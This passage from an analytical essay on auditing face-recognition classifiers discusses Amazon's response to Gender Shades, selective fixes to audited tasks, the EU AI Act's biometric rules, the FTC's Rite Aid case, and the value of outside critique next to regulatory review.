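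Wood was right that the tested version was out of date by publication, five months after the test. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using older versions, and asked how many had switched. Her question was reasonable, but rerunning the test just before publication would have shown what new customers were getting.

Amazon's objection about the confidence threshold was weaker. It recommended 99 percent for police searches, but a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used the service, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* also reports Buolamwini's reply that a wrong result can have a high confidence score. An auditor should test the settings that customers use as well as those the vendor recommends.

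Wood's other main point was that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police do. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same criticism of the news coverage, though it wrongly attributed IBM's 16.97 percent to the first audit. Both were right that a 31 percent error rate on gender doesn't measure how often the police would get a false match. Buolamwini replied that police can use gender to narrow a search, and that any system that analyzes faces needs testing for bias.

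Later evidence supported her concern about matching. In *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (2022), Raji and Buolamwini cite a US government test of 189 face-matching algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This shows that the fault was common in the industry, though not that Amazon's matching had it.

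Amazon also cited its own test on 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It reported no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. A test of this size would easily detect an error rate of 31 percent in one group of women. But Amazon tested the newer version and did not publish the pictures. The researchers also pointed out in their letter that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. Amazon's result was therefore compatible with Raji and Buolamwini's measurements of the older version.

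### Fixing only the tested task

An independent test in October 2019 suggests that Amazon's gender classifier really had improved. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Timnit Gebru and colleagues assembled CelebSET, a collection of 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. It has 20 people from each of the four groups in *Gender Shades*, with 20 pictures of each person. They tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups with the best and worst results:

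| Product | Gender | Age | Celebrity's name | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 3.0 |

With 400 pictures in each group, Microsoft's gap on gender came from a single picture and Amazon's from two. Both products had much larger gaps on some other task. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, had a much larger gap on gender, similar to those that *Gender Shades* found. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

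The gender results fit this explanation well, but the age results are weaker evidence. Raji and colleagues counted an age as correct if it was within eight years of the true one. On average, the lighter-skinned women in the pictures were 32 and the darker-skinned women 37, so part of the gap could arise because some ages are harder to judge than others. The 400 pictures in each group also show only 20 people. If a product misjudged the same people in every picture, the margin of error could be nearly as large as the gap. And nobody had measured the age gaps before *Gender Shades*, so they might already have been shrinking.

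A broader audit would make selective repair harder. The auditor could announce the main task in advance and choose two others at random just before the second test. Even then, comparing outputs would miss some design choices. When Raji and colleagues looked at which celebrities the products could name, about 75 percent of those they could match to an ethnicity on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37 percent on Microsoft's. (The fan websites they used for ethnicity labeled almost nobody as Hispanic, so these shares are rough.)

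### When the test becomes training data

A company can also improve its score by training on the test pictures. Raji and Buolamwini did not share their collection with any company between the two audits, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites and the paper explained how to assemble them. The low gender error rates on CelebSET suggest that Microsoft's improvement went beyond those portraits. But CelebSET also came from a public collection, and Raji and colleagues expected it to become obsolete once companies trained on it.

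To detect this, an auditor can publish half of the pictures and keep the other half for the second test. Suppose the error rate falls from 30 to 5 percent on the published half but only to 20 percent on the other. With 300 pictures in each half, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so most of the improvement on the published half probably comes from the classifier's exposure to those pictures. The unpublished pictures must be new to the company, but it may have kept those uploaded for the first test. The auditor can solve this by adding newly collected pictures to each test, and can repeat some old ones to keep the results comparable.

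Publishing pictures can also harm the people in them. The celebrities in CelebSET never agreed to take part, and many would not know they could ask to be removed. Balancing the groups adds to the problem, because collectors have to take a larger share of the pictures from groups that are scarce in the original source. Raji and colleagues calculate that a picture from the Black subgroup of their source was twice as likely to be included in CelebSET as one from the white subgroup.

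A company's attempt to fix the fault can expose many more people. IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr pictures without the consent of the people shown. Another company made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to the faces of millions of citizens. An auditor can't control what a company does next, but can ask in the notice where any new training pictures will come from. Sharing the audit's own pictures under license exposes people less than posting the pictures online, and publishing checksums still lets others confirm which files the auditor used.

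### Retraining, removing a feature and leaving the market

Retraining is the natural response to a gap in error rates. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had reduced errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Raji and Buolamwini's figures are consistent with that claim, showing a reduction of about 14 times for darker-skinned women. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that the company used new and more varied training data, revised its tests and improved the classifier. Because the company made these changes together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

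Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that even a small remaining gap can affect many people. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, a product that classified ten million pictures of darker-skinned women would misclassify 150,000 of them.

Retraining a classifier doesn't help if the objection is to its categories. In February 2020 Google stopped its Vision service from labeling people "man" or "woman", on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal gender. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the face service features that guessed gender, age and emotional state. Better accuracy would not have resolved the complaint these decisions address, because a classifier that labels 99.9 percent of politicians correctly may still misgender transgender people and has no correct label for someone who is nonbinary.

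Removing a label doesn't remove what the network has learned, though. A service without the label "woman" can still apply "hairstyle" mostly to women, and auditors can test for that with the method Schwemmer and colleagues used on portraits of members of Congress. Companies can also make a product harder to test by restricting access to it. IBM took face recognition out of its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. Raji and colleagues point out that business customers may keep using a product after outsiders lose access to it.

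A vendor can respond to objections about how customers use a system by no longer selling it. In her June 2018 letter to Amazon, quoted by FedScoop, Buolamwini wrote that even if its products were flawless, "the potential for abuse on historically marginalized communities would not be reduced." Two years later, during the protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the country had a federal law. *Gender Shades* probably contributed to these decisions, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more. When a vendor leaves the market, police can still buy from others.

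If an audit finds that a classifier's outputs change without warning, customers need to be able to keep using a version identified by its date, as Cummaudo and colleagues proposed. None of the responses above suits this kind of finding.

British policing offers more recent examples of what can follow a test. Essex Police paused its live cameras after one of its two tests, and the Home Office has bought a replacement for the face-search software that the National Physical Laboratory examined. In both cases a public body had arranged the test, so it had already accepted that the results might matter. But the replacement will change nothing until officers use it, so anyone repeating the laboratory's tests should first ask each force which version it runs and at what threshold.

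## The case for outside critique beside regulatory review

Companies can ignore an outside auditor much more easily than a regulator that can demand documents and impose penalties. Now that governments are writing rules for AI, outside auditors need a reason to think their work still adds something. The usual argument depends on what regulators look for, so this section starts with the rules.

### What the EU bans and inspects

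The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, four of which concern faces or other biometric data. Since February 2025, companies may not scrape pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face-recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use software to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may not identify people live in public places, with narrow exceptions. This last ban applies to using such systems but not to selling them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Labeling datasets remains legal, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, so auditors should still be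 able to sort test photographs by race.

Other biometric systems are legal but "high-risk". Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list of these systems, which identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive or protected characteristics, or recognize emotions. Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, will have to assess risks, train on good data, keep logs and documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve high accuracy. These duties start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as elevators and toys. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

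The standards also affect who does the checking. Under the wording before the July amendment, given in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has fully applied the official standards may assess its own biometric system. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. The provider can choose the assessor unless police or immigration authorities will use the system, in which case a regulator does the assessment.

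Regulators will be able to see far more than outside auditors. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers of high-risk systems must give regulators full access to documentation and to training and testing data. Regulators get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

Regulators can borrow methods from outsiders to test a finished system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) recommends six methods, from reading code to recruiting real users. The institute took the list largely from Sandvig and colleagues and credits academics and civil society groups with pioneering the methods. A regulator with the right powers could also order a company to build an API for the inspection, which no outsider can do.

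### Classifiers outside the high-risk list

The European Commission gives examples of where the high-risk biometric category begins and ends:

| System | High-risk as a biometric system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that gauge the mood of a concert crowd | Yes | They recognize emotions |
| Police body cameras that flag "aggressive posture" | Yes | They infer anger from faces and movement |
| Border cameras that guess age and gender | No, though assessing the risk a traveler poses could count under another heading | Age and gender are not sensitive characteristics |
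| Age checks for buying tobacco | No | Age is not a sensitive characteristic |
| Software that scans uploads for illegal pictures | No | It doesn't sort pictures by biometric data |
| A counter of how often news presenters smile | No | Seeing a smile is not inferring an emotion |

These examples are guidance, not law, and the Commission's May 2026 classification guidelines were a draft, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

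The high-risk biometric category leaves out much of what outsiders have tested. *Gender Shades* measured gender classifiers, which would usually fall outside the high-risk duties on this reading. The software that rejected Richard Lee's passport photograph would not be a high-risk biometric system either, because it did not identify him, infer a sensitive characteristic or read his emotions, though another part of the list might cover it. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to such products.

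The EU's July 2026 amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in December. Developers of general image generators must take reasonable steps to prevent such images, and the EU mentions content classification and filtering as possible steps. Yet a nudity filter used for this purpose is probably not high-risk, for the same reason as the upload scanner, so outsiders may have to measure how often it misses abusive images or blocks harmless ones.

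### The Rite Aid case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already acted against a company over face recognition. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it had previously marked as shoplifters or troublemakers. In *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the FTC announced a settlement that bars the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

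The FTC's complaint describes failures at several stages. VentureBeat reports that Rite Aid had loaded tens of thousands of low-quality pictures into the system, some from security footage and social media. The system produced thousands of false matches, some of which linked a customer to a suspect from thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. The company also told employees not to reveal the system to customers or the media.

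Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, as WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* notes, and the settlement means that no court tested them. The company described the system as a pilot program in a limited number of stores. Under the order it must delete the data and any algorithms made from it, and accept independent assessments, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an American campaign group.)

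Reporters had found part of the problem years earlier. Between October 2019 and July 2020, Reuters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found face recognition in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo Australia. In poorer areas, 17 of 25 stores had it, compared with 16 of the other 50. By counting cameras, the reporters learned whose faces the system was scanning, which no test of the software alone could have shown. They did not need to submit pictures or measure an error rate.

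Fortune (2023) credits the Reuters investigation with making Rite Aid drop the system in July 2020. The investigation may also have prompted the FTC's case. Rite Aid says the FTC began investigating only after the company had stopped using the system, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

### Faults defined in advance

The argument for outside critique is that official reviewers and conventional auditors look for faults that someone has already defined, and some important failures are not among them. People who build classifiers, use them or watch them closely can notice these failures, which official review can miss.

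Cen and Alur treat an audit as an evaluation against predetermined criteria. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes regulators' audits as tending to be procedural, such as checking whether a company handles personal data according to the rules, though the paper examined only two government bodies. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows the standards may be able to approve its own biometric system, so the people who write the standards largely decide which faults count.

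Regulators look for harms the law already recognizes, and detailed standards narrow the search further. A broad standard can still cover failures nobody foresaw. In the Rite Aid case, for example, the FTC charged the company with failing to take reasonable measures to prevent harm.

Böhlen criticizes auditing on similar grounds. He thinks an audit presupposes both that something is wrong and what kind of deficiency to look for. He also objects that auditors tend to simplify complicated decisions so that a wide audience can see the discrimination, citing Sandvig and colleagues. But Sandvig and colleagues present the simplicity as deliberate. Audits often serve as evidence in lawsuits, so researchers make them "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them." A fault that doesn't reduce to a comparison of two percentages is hard to present this way, but a regulator who has to defend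 a penalty in court will want the same simplicity.

Böhlen's criticism is truer of how most auditors work than of how they have to work. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages. The auditor first discovers harms, for example through reports from the people affected, then sets a standard, measures the system against it and publicizes the result. An auditor who works this way doesn't need to know the fault in advance. However, when Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, they found that most concentrated on measurement and few on discovery. Among papers that audited products, models or algorithms, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias and only 14 percent mentioned accountability.

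### Failures that nobody has listed

A failure outside the usual list may be important or just curious. Nobody was harmed when Böhlen's network mislabeled cans in a supermarket. The lack of an official category for agroforestry in Bali is a more important failure, because a classifier could be perfectly accurate on every official category and still omit the Tamblingan's evidence of sustainable land use from its map.

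Sandvig and colleagues similarly argue that the public may need to know how an algorithm behaves even when the law offers no remedy and probably nobody has committed a crime. Most earlier scholarship had approached algorithmic discrimination through regulation and legal tools such as the subpoena. They want scrutiny that legal tools alone can't supply, though they don't call those tools unnecessary. EU legislators seem to have accepted a version of this argument. Cen and Alur point out that the Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to platforms' data so that they can test for things regulators may not consider.

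Legislators can add an important failure to the list once they know about it, as the EU did with non-consensual sexual images, but someone has to notice it first. Böhlen cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people don't understand its consequences well enough to control it, and by the time the consequences are clear, control has become expensive. Outsiders who identify a failure early can give legislators more time to act before the technology is entrenched.

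### Who notices

Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that American Airlines' SABRE reservation system favored the company's own flights. This led to antitrust investigations, and in 1984 a US regulator required reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much each one counted. The same remedy would do little for a neural network, because users could not interpret its millions of weights.

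Sandvig and colleagues observe that a company's competitors have historically been the most likely to investigate this kind of misconduct. But competitors have little reason to expose a fault they share. All three companies in the first *Gender Shades* audit made the most errors on darker-skinned women, so none could have gained much by pointing it out in the others.

Böhlen uses an example from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela to suggest why a failure makes people look more closely. When a car won't start because its battery is dead, the driver is annoyed but may also start to think about electric circuits and how much hidden electronics controls everyday products. People who depend on a classifier have a similar reason to examine it when it fails. But inspectors can be curious too, and they will have access to the training data. Whether outsiders would notice more than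 inspectors with the same time and money is an open question.

A regulator could find out by giving two teams the same classifier and the same budget. One would work through the official checklist, while the other, made up of users, artists and former developers, would look for faults without one. Each team would confirm its suspicions on new pictures. If the teams confirm n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of these appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total number of faults is:

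n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If the checklist team confirms 12 faults and the second team 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 faults, of which the teams have found 18. Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the conspicuous faults. The number of faults that only the second team found, here six, is more useful. If those six turned out to be trivial, the case for outside critique would be much weaker.

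### Creativity and accounting

Böhlen asks who should do this kind of open-ended searching. He asks whether it could be public interest technology, which he describes as oversight by people who understand both regulation and technology, or algorithm auditing, though he says auditors tend to find what they already expect. He doesn't argue in detail against public interest technology. He tentatively answers that discovery is an act of creativity rather than accounting, because it requires people to think creatively and act spontaneously when they are uncertain.

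Böhlen follows the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz in criticizing the kind of creativity in which people pursue novelty for personal gain and neglect shared concerns. Reckwitz also describes a modest, local creativity that needs no audience, but Böhlen finds it too mild for the problems that machine learning causes. He favors a collaborative practice in which different groups study failures and develop algorithms together. They would ask what problem they are trying to solve and whether their solution is creating a new one.

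One of his examples of a constructive intervention is Adam Harvey's *Cluster Munition Detector Prototype* (2018). Others use the same detection technique to track faces or vehicles, but Harvey applied it to finding unexploded munitions, a use that could help mine-clearing crews. The project shows that someone chose the usual categories and could have chosen others, but it gives a regulator nothing to enforce.

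Böhlen also argues that software can't take over the search. Even if a program could detect economic inequality in a classifier's errors, it might fail on the next generation of classifiers, which would need another program, and so on. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but those people could be auditors who regularly revise their tests.

Creativity and accounting are also less opposed than Böhlen suggests. An auditor who looks closely at pictures may notice a possible fault, then count how often it occurs. Joy Buolamwini wants statistical and evocative audits used together because each supplies something the other lacks. Sandvig and colleagues want more auditing, done routinely by an "algorithm observatory" acting in the public interest. Both proposals leave room for the discoveries Böhlen values, as long as someone has time to look without a checklist.

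### Authority, money and reaching a decision-maker

Outsiders can't compel a company to do anything. Birhane and colleagues report that companies can easily ignore outside auditors and may attack their methods or retaliate. Few of the academic audits they reviewed had a clear effect. They judged journalists' audits the most effective, although journalists have no legal powers either. The comparison is lopsided because it covers two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, but hundreds of conference papers. Their advice to name a specific target and make specific demands is more useful. Reuters, for example, had a specific target in its investigation of Rite Aid.

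An outside critic's lack of authority matters less if a regulator can take up the finding. Birhane and colleagues describe the case of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. The company said it would stop analyzing applicants' faces, but only after EPIC had filed a formal complaint with the FTC.

The AI Act gives people in Europe a similar route. Under Recital 170, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the regulator must take complaints into account in its work, which is a weaker duty than investigating each one.

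The complaint also has to be about a breach of the Act, so critics have to connect their observation to a rule. Coralie Vogelaar's portraits, assembled from random parts of facial expressions, cast doubt on whether a program can read feelings from faces, but that doubt alone doesn't establish a breach. If Vogelaar learned that an employer was using such a program to monitor the feelings of its staff, she could report a banned practice, and the portraits would help to explain why it matters. A failure that breaks no rule can't be the subject of a complaint, so whoever finds it has to persuade legislators or the public. Artworks and journalism are most useful for this purpose.

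Even a good complaint achieves little unless a regulator is ready to handle it. EU countries had to designate their authorities by August 2025. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a contact point for only 8 of the 27 countries, and three of those await final approval. The list is updated continuously, so the number may rise. The Commission expects complaints from individuals to be "an essential contribution" to enforcement, so it evidently doesn't expect regulators to find every problem themselves.

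Funding is a harder problem, because a right to complain brings no money for the observatory that Sandvig and colleagues want. Outsiders also need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to test for bias. The July 2026 amendment lets more of the companies and public bodies that provide or use AI process such data for this purpose, under strict conditions. An outside auditor neither provides nor uses AI in this sense, and would need another legal basis, such as the consent of the people in the photographs.

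### Striking cases and ordinary ones

A striking case can distort priorities if it draws a regulator's attention away from something worse. Suppose a photo service handles ten million pictures of people a year and puts an offensive label on one in 100,000 of them, or 100 a year. Suppose also that a passport office receives 300,000 photographs a year and wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, or 6,000 a year. The rejections are unlikely to go viral. If a regulator has time for only one of these problems, the labels should come first only if each does at least 60 times as much harm as a rejection.

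A few striking errors might do as much harm as many routine ones. When Google's software labeled a Black man and his friend "gorillas", it insulted far more people than the two in the pictures, whereas many applicants whose photographs are rejected only have to take another. But a regulator can't compare the harm from the two problems without knowing how often each occurs, so an outsider with a striking case should estimate its frequency before filing a complaint.

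Regulators and auditors tend to favor faults that are easy to count, which distorts their priorities. A standard can easily cover a gap in error rates but may never address a misleading category. Striking cases can help correct this tendency, though they can also distort priorities.

### When improving a classifier makes a bad use respectable

Auditing can also help legitimize a use that the law should ban. A company narrows the gap in its error rates and announces that the product is fair, and people stop asking whether anyone should use it for that purpose. Birhane and colleagues mention critics who call such audits "audit washing", meaning a smokescreen for the company. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its hiring software and decided what the audit would cover. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

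In some uses, better accuracy increases the harm. Suppose police film a peaceful protest to identify its organizers, and the software recognizes 90 percent of the white organizers but only 70 percent of the Black ones. If an auditor reported this gap and the vendor closed it by raising the lower rate, the police would identify more of the Black organizers. The passport software is different because applicants benefit when the office stops rejecting their valid photographs.

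Before measuring anything, an auditor should ask whether the use would be acceptable if the classifier never made a mistake. If it wouldn't, a lower error rate is the wrong thing to demand. The Reuters count of cameras is useful evidence in such cases, because better software would not have changed which neighborhoods Rite Aid chose to watch.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction. An employer may not use software to read its employees' emotions at work, however accurate the software is, except for medical or safety reasons. A call center may use it on customers, and from December 2027 the software will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An inspector can check whether the software meets those requirements, but anyone who thinks call centers should not use it at all has to persuade legislators to extend the ban. That is possible, since the Act requires the EU to keep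 its list of banned practices under review.

The objection is a good reason to be careful about what an audit recommends, but not a reason for outsiders to stop measuring errors. Buolamwini published Amazon's error rates and also told the company that a flawless product could still be abused. Other auditors can also say in their reports which uses no error rate would justify.
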